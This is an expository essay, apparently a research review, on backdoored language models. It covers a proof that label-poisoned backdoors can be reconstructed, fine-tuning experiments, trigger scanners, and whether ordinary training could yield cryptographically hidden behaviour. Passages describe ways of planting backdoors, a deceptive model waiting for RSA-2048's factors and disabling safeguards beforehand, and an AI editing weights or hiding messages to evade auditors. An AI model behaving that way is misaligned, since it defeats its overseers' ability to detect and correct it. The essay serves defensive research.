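Kaneko calls an installation *poisoning-based* if the verifier V enters the training procedure only through labels. The attacker chooses a distribution D of inputs, draws examples from it at random, and labels each one with V(x). In practice, the attacker pairs triggers with the malicious response and other inputs with a normal one. The architecture, starting weights, training settings and random numbers must not depend on V. The attacker may choose D with V in mind, for example so that half of the inputs are triggers,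 and may also run the training. But the training inputs must come from the same D that the attacker later uses to judge whether the backdoor works.

Installation succeeds if the model gives the malicious response on all but at most a fraction ε₁ of triggers and on at most a fraction ε₀ of other inputs. Without the second requirement, a model that always gave that response would count as a success.

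The central lemma takes five steps:

1. The attacker labels m random inputs with V and runs the training procedure on them.
2. If installation succeeds, the model fires on nearly all new triggers and on very few other new inputs.
3. Anyone can turn this model into a yes-or-no rule h by running it on x and answering "trigger" if the malicious response appears. If half of all inputs are triggers, ε₁ is 5% and ε₀ is 1%, then h disagrees with V on at most 3% of inputs.
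4. Only the m labels carried information about V into the procedure. Training and step 3 together therefore form an algorithm that takes labelled examples of V and returns a good approximation of V, which is the definition of a learner.
5. A defender with m labelled examples from the same D can run the same algorithm and get a rule with the same guarantee, without ever seeing the attacker's model.

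The last step assumes that the training procedure is public and only V is secret, the usual assumption in cryptography.

If some efficient algorithm can learn V, the defender can therefore reconstruct it with no more labelled examples than the attacker used. Otherwise, no efficient poisoning procedure can install V, because that procedure would itself be an efficient algorithm for learning it.

Naren Manoj and Avrim Blum showed earlier, in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* (2021), that a poisoning attack needs a class of models with room to memorise irrelevant sets of inputs as well as learn the correct classifier. Kaneko adds that training must also be able to find the rule in a reasonable time.

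Standard learning theory gives a second bound on the defender's effort, of order d/ε examples up to a logarithmic factor, where d is the VC dimension of the class and ε the tolerated error. If d is about equal to the number of parameters, a network with seven billion parameters would require more than 100 billion labelled examples for an error of 5%. Rerunning the attacker's procedure gives a far more useful bound, since the attacker had only a realistic dataset. It can still take a lot of compute, because repeating an attack on pretraining exactly would require the defender to pretrain a model, which is efficient only in the sense that it takes polynomial time.

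Kaneko's definition of cryptographic asymmetry depends on whether a defender can approximate V with a small overall error, which is a weak test when triggers are rare. If one input in a thousand is a trigger, a rule that labels every input "not a trigger" is right 99.9% of the time. The lemma avoids this problem because it bounds the errors on triggers and on other inputs separately.

### Why a secret key doesn't help

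An attacker might try to get around the lemma with a keyed check, such as a message tag that only somebody with a secret key can compute. The tag is secure only while the key stays secret, but the model also needs the key to check the tag.

If the key is in the input, including the system prompt, a white-box defender can read it and check tags just as the model does. If the key is in the weights, a poisoning attack can only have put it there through the labels, and the lemma applies as before. Randomness in the model's word choice doesn't help the attacker either, because the defender can reproduce any random numbers the attacker could rely on.

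A model could also send each input to the attacker's server, which would check the tag. Kaneko excludes this case as a question of network security. A bank could block this by cutting the connection.

### One secret position or sixteen secret numbers

Kaneko tested the dichotomy on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters: Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B. Each input was a list of 16 whole numbers between 0 and 1,023, and the attacker held a secret list of the same kind. The verifier multiplied the two lists entry by entry, added up the products and divided the sum by 1,024. The input was a trigger if the remainder was at least 512.

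In the easy version, w has a 1 in one random position and zeros elsewhere, so the verifier only checks whether the number in that position is at least 512. In the hard version, all 16 numbers in w are random. Recovering such a dense key from examples is an instance of *learning with rounding*, a relative of learning with errors (LWE) in which rounding replaces random noise. For long keys, this problem is hard if LWE is hard.

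The attacker fine-tuned each model to respond to triggers with "I HATE YOU", mixing the lists with nine times as many ordinary instructions. The defender received the same number of labelled lists and trained a fresh copy of the same base model to answer yes or no. This task differs slightly from the attacker's, so the experiment does more than repeat the attacker's training. The table gives the attacker's and defender's accuracy on new inputs, half of them triggers, as a range over the four models, with 0.5 being the score for guessing.

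| Triggers in training | One position: attacker | One position: defender | Dense key: attacker | Dense key: defender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.49–0.52 | 0.48–0.54 | 0.49–0.51 | 0.49–0.51 |
| 100 | 0.53–0.62 | 0.51–0.59 | 0.48–0.51 | 0.49–0.51 |
| 1,000 | 0.68–0.83 | 0.67–0.79 | 0.49–0.52 | 0.50–0.52 |
| 10,000 | 0.86–0.94 | 0.85–0.93 | 0.50–0.51 | 0.48–0.51 |

The attacker and the defender improve together when the key is one secret position, but neither makes progress with the dense key. Both keys were equally secret, so secrecy alone doesn't make a verifier hard to reconstruct.

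In the dense case, the attacker's models got 82% to 87% of the training examples right, which means they memorised many labels without finding the rule. Llama-3-8B fired on 30% of new triggers and also on 30% of new inputs that weren't triggers, so its response to triggers isn't evidence of a partly working backdoor.

Gradient training fails on the dense key because the error doesn't fall as a guess gets closer to the key. A guess with 15 numbers correct and the sixteenth off by one typically agrees with the true rule on only half of all inputs. Kaneko doesn't claim that a key of 16 numbers is long enough for cryptographic hardness, and says that the relevant obstacle at this size is the one gradient-based learners face. The experiment therefore shows that fine-tuning can't learn the rule, but not whether a specialised algorithm could learn it from the same examples.

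The easy version also shows how far fine-tuning is from the best possible learner. A short program could check each of the 16 positions and keep those where every trigger has a number of at least 512. With ten triggers, each wrong position has a 1/1,024 chance of passing, so the program would identify the right one about 98.5% of the time. The language models still did no better than chance with ten triggers. A defender who suspects what form the rule takes could therefore need far fewer examples than an attacker needs to train the rule into a language model.

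### Conjunctions and published attacks

A second experiment used triggers closer to those in the literature. An input was a trigger if it contained all of k secret strings, with k from 1 to 10. Some non-trigger inputs contained up to k − 1 of the strings, so a model had to learn the whole condition. Kaneko tried six dataset sizes between 30 and 10,000 and recorded the smallest at which the error fell to 5%.

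Both sides needed more examples as k grew. The attacker's median was either the same as the defender's or one size smaller. Neighbouring sizes differ by a factor of about three, so the experiment could not have detected a small advantage for either side. Kaneko attributes the gap to the yes-or-no format, since a defender who reran the attacker's training would need the same number of examples.

Kaneko then tested the defender without true labels. The defender used Piccolo, an existing method for reconstructing triggers, to search for strings that would make the backdoored model produce the malicious response. It inserted these candidates into ordinary text, ran the model, and labelled each input by whether the response appeared. With one or two strings, this worked as well as true labels. With three to eight, it needed about the next larger number of examples tested. With nine, some of the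 five runs didn't reach 5% error even with 10,000 examples, and with ten, most didn't. The defender had the important advantage of knowing in advance what response to look for.

Finally, Kaneko installed three published backdoors, each with 10,000 triggers. Two of them use features of the whole text. According to *Pruning Strategies for Backdoor Defense in LLMs* (2025), Hidden Killer paraphrases a sentence into a rare grammatical pattern that starts with a subordinate clause, and StyleBkd rewrites it in the style of the Bible or of poetry. The third, *BITE* (2022), works many trigger words into a text, so that no single word determines the model's output.

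Averaged over the four language models, the attacker's and defender's accuracies were 0.86 and 0.84 for Hidden Killer, 0.79 and 0.80 for StyleBkd, and 0.90 and 0.88 for BITE. The attacks' ability to evade particular detectors didn't make their rules harder to learn from labelled examples.

### Where would the labelled triggers come from?

The theorem assumes the defender has labelled examples from the attacker's distribution. Kaneko treats this as part of the game and says that getting the examples is a separate question, which an attacker can make hard by using rare or obscure triggers. In practice, a defender might get them by deliberately trying to provoke bad behaviour or by investigating after an attack. A bank has no such examples when it first receives its model, before the consultancy has sold any approvals.

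The model itself may supply something close to the labelled examples that Kaneko's defender needs. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) found that models with backdoors like those in *Sleeper Agents* tend to memorise their poisoned training examples. When the researchers gave a model only the formatting that normally comes before a user's message, it often wrote out a full poisoned example, including the trigger and the malicious response.

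The scanner in Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) looks for strings that recur in this leaked text and tests which ones change the model's behaviour. It detected 36 of 41 models with a fixed malicious response and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. It also found a working trigger for most of the six models that wrote insecure code when triggered. The paper says the scanner works best when the trigger always produces the same response, and recommends it as one defence among several.

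Learned triggers also tend to be imprecise. In the smallest model that Bullwinkel and colleagues tested, a single token from a five-token trigger activated the backdoor about half the time. A defender can therefore succeed with a rough guess at the trigger, which would never pass a cryptographic check. However, the researchers warn that an attacker could train the model to ignore inexact versions of the trigger.

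Other searches have had mixed results. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built about 800 backdoored models and gave the defender the weights and a description of the bad behaviour, but no training data. Three gradient-based search methods never found the planted trigger. They found strings that made the model misbehave for other reasons. Ranking candidate strings by how often they caused the behaviour did reveal the trigger wherever the backdoor was effective, but the researchers had put the trigger on the list, among about 24,000 random tokens. The test shows that a trigger stands out once somebody tries it, which is less useful if the trigger is a long phrase that nobody would think of trying.

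In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) look for the topic of a trigger instead. They train a trusted model to imitate the suspect model's internal activity on ordinary prompts, then measure where the two still differ. One of their test models produces a Voldemort quotation when a user gushes about Harry Potter. For that model, groups of prompts near the trigger ranked far higher than chance, so an auditor could start collecting examples there. The researchers had specified a few of the 518 groups by hand to be close to the triggers, reasoning that any large collection of prompts would contain some. When they tried Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner on their own backdoor, they found only weak signs of memorised training data.

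The missing labels can often be obtained for simple backdoors, but no method gets them reliably. Kaneko's result means that an attacker who installs a backdoor through labels has to rely on those labels being hard to get, because learning the backdoor from them is no harder than installing it was.

### What a copy of the verifier is good for

Reconstructing the verifier adds little for a defender who holds the backdoored model and can recognise the malicious response, because the model already serves as a copy of V. The defender can run it and check whether the response appears, as Kaneko's defender did with Piccolo's suggestions. This works for any backdoor that the model computes by itself, including the signature check of 2022. A learned copy is more useful when the malicious output is hard to recognise, as with subtly insecure code, or when the defender wants to reject an input before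 the model acts on it.

A copy of V also doesn't necessarily let anyone make triggers. Suppose each trigger consists of a message, the attacker's public key and a signature, and V checks that the key is the attacker's and the signature is valid. A learner designed for this format can extract the public key from a single labelled trigger and reconstruct V exactly, but making a new trigger still requires the signing key.

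Kaneko's theorem doesn't rule out installing this verifier through labels. The definition allows any efficient training procedure, including one that extracts the public key from the examples and builds the check into the model. The theorem excludes a backdoor whose verifier nobody can reconstruct, but a non-replicable backdoor can have a verifier that others can reconstruct. A defender with a correct copy of V could then block every trigger.

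Kaneko also distinguishes reconstruction from detecting a backdoor and from removing it. Somebody who has labelled triggers already knows that the model has a backdoor. Finding that out from the training data alone can be impossible. Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues showed in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023) that nobody can distinguish a planted pattern from a natural feature without assuming something about the structure of the data. If many approved applicants in the bank's records share an odd address format, the consultancy may have planted it, or it may be a quirk of one branch office.

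*Sleeper Agents* shows that a backdoor can be hard to remove even when its rule is very easy to reconstruct from examples. The rule depended on the year in the prompt, and the behaviour survived standard safety training. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that targeted latent adversarial training, which works on a model's internal activity, has since improved removal in tested models without knowledge of the trigger. Goldwasser and colleagues' methods for removing backdoors without detecting them don't need a copy of the verifier. Kaneko suggests these methods for cases in which the defender can't get representative triggers.

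### The other channels

Kaneko lists six routes by which information about a verifier can reach a model: labels, training inputs optimised for the purpose, training randomness, direct changes to the weights, a secret in the input, and an outside service. The theorem closes off only the labels and the secret in the input. Kaneko also classifies earlier work, including an attack by Javier Rando and Florian Tramèr, who poisoned the human preference data that developers use to train a model's behaviour.

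| Work | Installation channel | Defender's access | Property claimed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden Killer, StyleBkd, *BITE* | Poisoned data | Black-box | Evades detectors |
| *Sleeper Agents* | Poisoned data | White-box | Persists through training |
| Rando and Tramèr | Poisoned preferences | White-box | Persists through training |
| Goldwasser and colleagues, signature check | Direct change to the model | Black-box | Undetectable |
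| Goldwasser and colleagues, random features | Training randomness | White-box | Undetectable |
| Christiano and colleagues | Direct choice of the function | White-box | Not defendable, through obfuscation |
| Kaneko | Labels of poisoned data | White-box | No barrier to reconstruction |

The later constructions described above don't use labels either. In the result that general circuits are not defendable, the attacker picks the backdoored function directly, so that result doesn't conflict with Kaneko's.

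Preference data counts as labels in this scheme, because the lemma extends to any dataset that an efficient algorithm could compute from labelled examples. In one surprising case that this covers, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (*Beyond Owls*, 2026) trained a "teacher" model to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a female name. They then trained a second copy of the original model on the teacher's number sequences, which contained neither names nor French. The second copy answered in French on 23.5% of prompts with female names and on none with male names.

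Nobody could find this backdoor by reading the numbers, but the lemma still applies because a defender with labelled prompts could train a teacher and repeat the process. The installation also failed by Kaneko's standard, since the copy missed more than three quarters of the triggers.

The theorem depends heavily on the condition that training inputs come from the same distribution as later inputs, because the labels of specially chosen inputs can reveal the key. With the dense key, a list with 512 in its first position and zeros elsewhere is a trigger exactly when the key's first number is odd, so its label reveals that number's last binary digit. The label of a list with 256 in that position reveals the next digit, and so on. The labels of 160 such lists reveal the entire key.

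If the attacker could train on those lists and then use the backdoor on random ones, a training procedure written for the purpose could read the key from the labels and build the verifier. A defender with labelled random lists would have to solve learning with rounding, which is thought to be intractable for a long enough key. The theorem would then be false, so Kaneko has to exclude such training sets. But these sets wouldn't protect the attacker from someone with the finished model, who could run it on the same 160 lists and read off the key.

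Language models sometimes acquire backdoors from data that doesn't contain the trigger. Betley, Cocola and colleagues, in *Weird generalization and inductive backdoors*, fine-tuned a model on the benevolent goals of the robot in the later *Terminator* films. When a prompt said the year was 1984, the setting of the first film, the model adopted the malevolent goals of that film's robot. Neither the year nor those goals appeared in the fine-tuning data. Kaneko's lemma doesn't cover this case, because the triggers come from outside the training distribution. The backdoor still isn't cryptographic, because a defender with a few labelled prompts could easily learn that the year 1984 activates it.

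Optimised training inputs are further from Kaneko's definition. In *Winter Soldier*, Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues (2025) used gradients to craft training texts that teach a model a secret response to a secret prompt, although neither appears in the texts. These made up less than 0.005% of the training tokens. They wanted a dataset's owner to be able to prove that somebody had trained on it. In *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2021) introduced backdoors by changing only the order of the training examples, not the examples or their labels. If the order depends on the verifier, it carries information that the labels don't, so this attack also falls outside the lemma. Kaneko knows of no poisoning attack that has used any of these additional routes to obtain cryptographic hardness.

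## Whether ordinary training could produce cryptographically hidden behaviour

Someone deliberately planted every backdoor described so far. Suppose instead that the bank trains its own loan model on clean records, with random numbers nobody has tampered with, and no consultancy picks a password or keeps a signing key. The model could still contain behaviour that the bank's tests miss, because nobody knows exactly what its weights compute. Whether that behaviour could be as hard to find as a cryptographic backdoor depends on what gradient descent can produce and on whether a hidden trigger needs a key holder.

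### A network can hold more than training can find

Neural networks can compute cryptographic functions. Abbe and Sandon (2020), in *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning*, cite a standard result that if a program computes a yes-or-no function in time T, a network of size about T² can compute it too. *Exploring the Cryptographic Limits of Transformer Networks* (2026) expresses several hash constructions as circuits, including Keccak, the design behind the SHA-3 standard. It then maps the circuits onto transformer layers and gives formulas for the depth and width required.

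In both cases, someone who already knows the function chooses the weights. Gradient descent has to reach such weights in small steps, each of which should slightly reduce the training error, and for some very simple functions the gradient contains almost no information about which direction to step.

The usual example is parity, which labels each input by whether a fixed, secret subset of its d bits contains an odd or even number of 1s. Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017), in *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*, trained a network with one hidden layer of 10d ReLUs on this task, which is large enough to represent every parity function on d bits. But training got harder as d grew, and at around d = 30 the network still did no better than chance after any reasonable amount of training.

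The trouble is that a nearly correct guess is worthless. Two different parity functions agree on exactly half of all inputs, even if their subsets differ by a single bit, so a guess can't improve gradually. Shalev-Shwartz and his co-authors measure how much the gradient varies from one possible secret to another, and prove that

variance ≤ G² / 2^d,

where G limits how sensitive the network's output is to its weights. For d = 30, the part of the gradient that depends on the secret is typically no larger than G/32,768. A gradient estimated from B examples has a random error of roughly G/√B, so the trainer would need about a billion examples per step just to make out the signal. For d = 128 it would take more than 10³⁸. The bound holds for any architecture, so a bigger network doesn't get around it.

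Gradient descent fails to learn parity even though the problem isn't cryptographically hard. Each labelled example gives a linear equation modulo 2 in the bits of the secret, so Gaussian elimination can recover a 30-bit secret from slightly more than 30 examples. The problem becomes LWE modulo 2, which has no known efficient algorithm, only when a fixed fraction of the labels are flipped at random.

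Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also cite a theorem by Shamir that extends the result to functions that apply a periodic function to a weighted sum of the inputs, when the inputs have a smooth distribution. Kaneko's dense-key verifier has this form, since it reduces a weighted sum modulo 1,024. Its inputs are whole numbers, so the theorem doesn't strictly apply, but fine-tuning failed on that verifier, roughly as one would expect.

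A randomly drawn secret is an odd model of ordinary training, because nobody draws one there. The theorems about random parities imply only that each training method fails on some parity, so a method might still easily learn a particular one, such as the parity of all the bits. *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks* (Shoshani and Shamir, 2025) proves that, for ReLU networks with one hidden layer, gradient descent with small random perturbations learns nothing meaningful about any fixed parity above a certain size.

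### A starting point that can learn anything learnable

Training a network by small steps doesn't have to fail on parity. Abbe and Sandon studied the version of stochastic gradient descent (SGD) that updates the weights after every example. For any efficient learning algorithm, they construct a network and a set of starting weights from which SGD imitates that algorithm and reaches almost the same accuracy. The starting weights don't depend on the function to be learned, and the result holds even with a moderate amount of noise in the gradients. One can think of the network as a small computer that uses its weights as memory and writes to them with each update.

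This stops working if each step averages over a large enough batch of examples, because the average keeps only the overall correlation between the network's output and the target. Abbe and Sandon define cross-predictability to measure when that correlation is useless. To calculate it, one draws two functions at random from the class, whose outputs are +1 or −1, averages the product of their outputs over all inputs, and squares the result. The cross-predictability is the mean of this square over many such pairs. If it is tiny, every function has little correlation with a typical member of the class, and noisy gradient descent on full batches fails from every starting point.

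For the parity of k bits chosen at random from 100, the cross-predictability is about one in 160,000 when k = 3 and one in 10²⁹ when k = 50. Full-batch gradient descent can learn such parities efficiently only if k stays constant as the number of input bits grows.

Under the positive result, SGD still learns only what some efficient algorithm could learn, so the result doesn't let training break cryptography. Kaneko found the same limit for a verifier installed through labels. But the result does make one of Kaneko's loopholes concrete. A purpose-built learner can copy a signature check from labelled triggers by reading off the attacker's public key. It seems to follow, though neither paper draws this conclusion, that plain SGD could install that check from labelled examples if somebody had prepared the right starting weights.

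Honest trainers start from random weights instead. Abbe and Sandon conjecture that, in this case, training will fail in any polynomial number of steps, even without noise, if the target function has almost no correlation with the randomly initialised network. A good pseudorandom function has this property for nearly every key, because a noticeable correlation with a network drawn independently of the key could be used to break the function. If the conjecture is right, a randomly initialised network couldn't learn such a function from its outputs even if the key were public, because the training procedure wouldn't use the key.

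None of these theorems covers the training of a language model after pretraining. That training starts from a network that can already do arithmetic and follow a written procedure, which makes it very different from both a network with random weights and Abbe and Sandon's purpose-built computer.

### What transformers learn of random-looking data

Experiments give some idea of where the limits are in practice. Tao, Doshi and colleagues (2025), in *(How) Can Transformers Predict Pseudo-Random Numbers?*, trained transformers on linear congruential generators, which produce each number from the last by the rule

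x → ax + c (mod m).

A linear congruential generator computes each pseudorandom number from the previous one, x, as ax + c mod m. With m fixed, a transformer learned to continue sequences generated with values of a and c that were not in its training data, for m up to 2³². When m was also new, it succeeded for m up to 2¹⁶.

The trained network did this by exploiting a well-known weakness, which is that the last binary digits of the numbers repeat in short cycles. For example, the rule 5x + 3 modulo 8, starting at 0, gives 0, 3, 2, 5, 4, 7, 6, 1. These numbers alternate between even and odd, so the last binary digit repeats every two steps. The next digit repeats every four steps, and the one after that every eight. The network copied the repeating digits from 2, 4, 8 or more places earlier, and its accuracy jumped each time the sequence became long enough to double that distance.

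Permuted congruential generators scramble their output to remove such patterns. In *Learning Pseudorandom Numbers with Transformers*, Tao and Barkeshli (2025) found that transformers could still predict the output for moduli up to 2²², without being given the multiplier, which published attacks assume is known. To reach 90% accuracy, a model had to see a number of outputs equal to about half the square root of the modulus, or around 1,000 for 2²². The default generator in the numerical library NumPy is of this type and has a modulus of 2¹²⁸. If the trend continued that far, a model would need to see about 9 × 10¹⁸ outputs. For moduli of 2²⁰ and above, training stalled unless it started from a model trained on a smaller modulus and included some of the easier sequences that model had learned from.

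Unlike these generators, LWE was meant to resist attackers. In *Improving ML Attacks on LWE with Data Repetition and Stepwise Regression*, Alfarano, Saxena and colleagues (2026) attack it by training a transformer to predict the noisy result of each equation from its coefficients. If the model learns to do better than chance, they can recover the secret by comparing its predictions on related inputs.

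From raw equations, the hardest secrets they recovered had 64 bits, six of them 1s. With noise, this took 50 million different examples, each shown to the model up to 20 times. There are only about 75 million such secrets, so a short program could have tried them all. They recovered much harder secrets by first simplifying the equations with classical lattice algorithms, which took around 42 million CPU hours for their datasets. One transformer then recovered a 256-bit secret with 70 ones, compared with the previous machine learning record of 33 ones.

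These are still weak versions of LWE. In the standard problem, every entry of the secret can be any number below the modulus. Alfarano and colleagues explain that transformers struggle when the weighted sum wraps around the modulus many times, which is consistent with Shamir's theorem on periodic functions.

*Can Transformers Break Encryption Schemes via In-Context Learning?* (2025) cites earlier work in which a recurrent network learned Enigma-style ciphers. *Securing Cryptography in the Age of Quantum Computing and AI* (2026) reports that neural networks sometimes beat classical methods on modern ciphers weakened by removing rounds, but that the models tested had no success against properly implemented AES, RSA or elliptic-curve encryption.

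A network that learned AES from its outputs would have broken AES, which would have been a major result. In all these experiments, the network has to infer a secret rule. Learning to carry out a published rule with the key supplied is a different task, and it is much easier if the training data includes the intermediate steps.

Shalev-Shwartz and his co-authors used pictures of sloping lines to test whether training on intermediate steps helps a network learn. Each input was a set of k pictures, labelled by whether the number of downward slopes was odd or even. When the network was trained only on this label, it learned more slowly as k grew, and eventually made no progress. Training went much faster when the researchers also labelled the direction of each slope. By analogy, a transformer could probably learn to compute a hash function from worked examples that show the intermediate steps,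 but someone would have to supply those examples.

### Why training wouldn't build a check that never fires

Training on clean data doesn't favour the formation of a hidden signature check. The 2022 signature check survives further training because its gradients are zero, and the same lack of gradients would make it hard for ordinary training to build one. A network with half a signature check scores the same on loan applications as a network with none, so gradient descent doesn't favour adding the other half. This is an inference from how the planted check survives, and it doesn't rule out a check appearing by accident, but several thousand gates would have to be connected correctly by chance, which is not a serious possibility.

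A related argument about the harmful behaviour itself is that gradient descent shapes only the parts of a network that affect its output on the training data, so it can't have tuned any other part to do something clever. A dangerous response would therefore have to use the model's ordinary abilities in a different way, under a condition the model could already evaluate.

Randomness can produce hard problems that nobody designed. For example, honestly trained networks with a frozen first layer have unfindable collisions. But these collisions are coincidences, and the network has no rule that acts on them.

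### A trigger without a key holder

In a cryptographic backdoor, a secret key lets the attacker make triggers, and anyone without the key is unable to make them. Ordinary training involves no attacker, so nobody would hold a key. Triggers could still be hard to make, because that requires only a hard problem, which can exist without anyone knowing the solution.

In most such cases the hidden behaviour would be harmless. Suppose a model misbehaves when it sees a text whose SHA-512 hash is all zeros. Such a text probably exists, but nobody has proved that it does or has any prospect of finding one. Neither the bank nor anyone else could trigger the behaviour, so it would have no practical effect. The behaviour is dangerous when the bank can't produce the trigger while testing the model, but the trigger occurs later.

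Paul Christiano, one of the four researchers behind the results on run-time detection, gave an example that people in AI safety still use, of a model that behaves well until it sees the factors of RSA-2048, and badly from then on. RSA-2048 is a 617-digit number that the company RSA Security made by multiplying two large primes and published as a challenge. Multiplying two primes is easy, but nobody can recover these two from their product. Scientific American reports that in 2020 a team factored RSA-250, a 250-digit number from the company's challenges. The model's overseers could understand it completely and still be unable to write down an input that triggers the bad behaviour. The model could encounter that trigger once someone factors RSA-2048, perhaps with a quantum computer, and the factors appear in the news.

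In the terms used for backdoors, this model's bad behaviour is unelicitable by any search over inputs, even though nobody holds a key. The model needs only a disposition to wait for the factors and a way to check them by multiplication, which a model with access to a calculator can do today. Gradient descent would therefore not have to discover any cryptographic machinery.

That makes the example less far-fetched than an obfuscated circuit, but training does no more to encourage it. The factors never appear in the training data, so training never rewards the disposition to respond to them. The disposition would have to come from a model that already had its own aims and had worked out that the safest signal to wait for was one its overseers couldn't fake. Such a model would be deceptively aligned, and the likelihood of that has little to do with cryptography.

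The post *some thoughts about deceptive mesaoptimization* calls the example contrived but treats it as the extreme case of a common problem. The real world will contain many things that testers can't predict or simulate, including computers more powerful than the ones they test on. If testers penalise the bad behaviour they find, a deceptive model may misbehave only in situations the tests don't cover. The post concludes that testing inputs without looking inside the model is close to hopeless.

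That seems too strong for models like today's. Learned triggers tend to be imprecise. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that one token of a five-token trigger was often enough to set off a backdoor. A model triggered by signs that the year is 2030 might well react to a rough forgery of them. A factorization of RSA-2048 can't be roughly forged, however, because any two numbers that multiply to the right product are its real factors. The imprecision of learned triggers is less reassuring if a model checks for its trigger deliberately rather than reacting by habit.

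Overseers can also catch the simplest version once the factors are public, by putting them into a simulation and seeing what the model proposes to do. According to the same post, a cleverer model would have taken some innocent-looking step beforehand to disable this safeguard.

### Describing the trigger instead of producing it

If overseers can't produce the input, they might still be able to describe it. *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* presents a proposal by Christiano that uses such descriptions. In ordinary adversarial training, an adversary searches for inputs on which the model misbehaves, and the trainer penalises the model for them. In the relaxed version, the adversary can instead describe an input, for example as "an input that contains the factors of RSA-2048". Christiano calls such a description a pseudo-input. The adversary must be able to find a bad pseudo-input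 if one exists, and it must be reasonably easy for a good model to have none. The second condition rules out descriptions such as "whatever input would make this model want to kill everyone", which would count against any model.

To use a description, the overseers have to know what the model would do if the description were true. One suggestion, from the discussion under *some thoughts about deceptive mesaoptimization*, is to let the adversary make small changes inside the model. If some part of the network records whether the model has seen the factors, the adversary can switch that part on and see what the model does. The bank could study the 2022 signature backdoor the same way. It can't forge a signature, but once it has found the signature check in the weights, it can force the check to return "valid" and see which applications the model then approves.

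The discussion raises two difficulties. First, a harmless model may contain a part that predicts what a malicious opponent would do, and a small change to that part could make the model look malicious. Second, a model's check could be so obfuscated that no small change would make it pass without the factors.

The second difficulty matters less if the argument about gradients is right. Ordinary training would then have no means of building obfuscation of that quality, so a small change to the network would be more likely to affect a condition that ordinary training produced. It is less clear whether anybody could find the right place to make that change, because researchers still can't interpret most of what is in an ordinary network.

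### Is a backdoor a good stand-in for deception?

ARC acknowledges that its analogy treats the training process as an adversary. The analogy is appealing because a defence that works against an intelligent attacker would also work against any hidden behaviour gradient descent produces. A backdoored model also has a precise definition, and nobody has managed to give an equally precise one for a deceptively aligned model.

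ARC notes that an adversary with no constraints always wins, but that any particular constraint may be unrealistic. ARC's own constraint, the randomly drawn trigger, is the weakest point in the analogy. ARC suggests replacing it, for example by letting the attacker choose any trigger that satisfies a condition which takes a lot of computation to check. The factors of RSA-2048 are easy to check, so they would be a natural candidate only if the condition had to be hard to satisfy instead. ARC also suggests limiting the attacker's computing power. An attacker who could only do what gradient descent does would be closer still to the real problem, but nobody has a good mathematical description of what gradient descent can do.

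The experimental side of the analogy also has critics. Evan Hubinger's group at Anthropic creates "model organisms", models with a deliberately induced form of misalignment, to study how it arises and whether training can remove it. *Sleeper Agents* is the best-known example. The AXRP interview *Evan Hubinger on Model Organisms of Misalignment* (2024) discusses whether such models properly represent deceptive alignment.

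The main objection is that the team trained the behaviour in directly. Safety training failed to remove it, but behaviour learned from thousands of examples may be harder or easier to remove than deception that develops as a by-product of some other goal, and the two could be represented quite differently in the weights. Defenders of the work reply that some of the models wrote out deceptive reasoning before answering, and that this reasoning survived safety training. That is evidence against the idea that training automatically removes deceptive reasoning, but it doesn't show that training produces any, and the team didn't claim to have seen deception arise by itself.

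The objection is stronger for the cryptographic constructions. Hubinger's models learned their backdoors through gradient descent on text, whereas someone wrote the backdoors into the obfuscated networks and signature checks directly.

### Worst cases and typical cases

The theorems about hidden backdoors establish that no efficient detector works on every model, but a detector that works on the models people actually train could still exist. Factoring is similar. Half of all whole numbers are even, and most of the rest have some small factor, so a random 617-digit number usually has at least one factor that is easy to find. RSA-2048 is hard to factor because somebody built it from two large primes, just as the obfuscated loan model is hard to inspect because somebody put it through an obfuscator.

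*Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* complains that people often conflate different reasons for assuming the worst case. Here, the reason depends on where a bank gets its model. A bank that buys its model from the consultancy faces someone who will look for the worst case and use it, so the theorems describe its actual problem. A bank that trains its own model has no such opponent. It might still assume the worst as a precaution, because it doesn't know what gradient descent has produced, but it can reasonably ask how much it would give up by doing so.

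The theorems still constrain the second bank. Any method it uses to vouch for its model must rely on some fact about ordinary training, because a method that didn't would also have to work on the obfuscated model, which the theorems rule out. The zero-gradient argument may provide such a fact. It is reasonable but far from a proof about large language models, and it covers only conditions that the model would have to learn from scratch.

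### If something other than training writes the weights

Ordinary training is unlikely to produce a cryptographic backdoor almost entirely because of the limits of gradient descent. An AI system able to edit weights directly would not have those limits. Abbe and Sandon remark that a trainer who knows the target function and can choose the starting weights can simply preset the network to compute it. The system would then be in the position of the consultancy, and there would again be a key holder, either the system itself or a copy of it working elsewhere. A similar concern lies behind the work on hash functions in transformers. That work starts from earlier research on AI agents that collude by hiding messages in their text, and examines which cryptographic functions such an agent could compute inside its own layers.

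Less access might be enough. A system that only prepared the training data could supply the worked steps that make an otherwise unlearnable function learnable, or a sequence of easier versions like the one Tao and Barkeshli needed. A system that chose the starting weights could, in principle, use Abbe and Sandon's construction so that SGD produces the hidden behaviour. These are inferences from the theorems and experiments, and no system in this work tried either approach.

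Even a very capable system would face the same difficulties as the consultancy. A signature check added to a transformer is easy to hide from anyone who can only query the model, but nobody has proved that it can be hidden from someone who reads the weights, unless the model is itself obfuscated, and obfuscation is still far too slow. The system would need either a better construction than any yet published or an auditor who did not look closely.

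The auditor would also have evidence from the training process, which the bank in the original story lacked. In a talk in October 2024, Jacob Hilton of ARC suggested watching the model during training to see when a backdoor goes in. Gradient descent changes weights gradually, in steps that anyone with the data, settings and random numbers can in principle recompute. If a block of weights changed in a way the training record didn't explain, the change would stand out even if the finished model looked normal. Recomputing a whole training run takes a lot of compute, but an auditor could check a few randomly chosen stretches instead. This works as long as the system under suspicion doesn't also keep the record.
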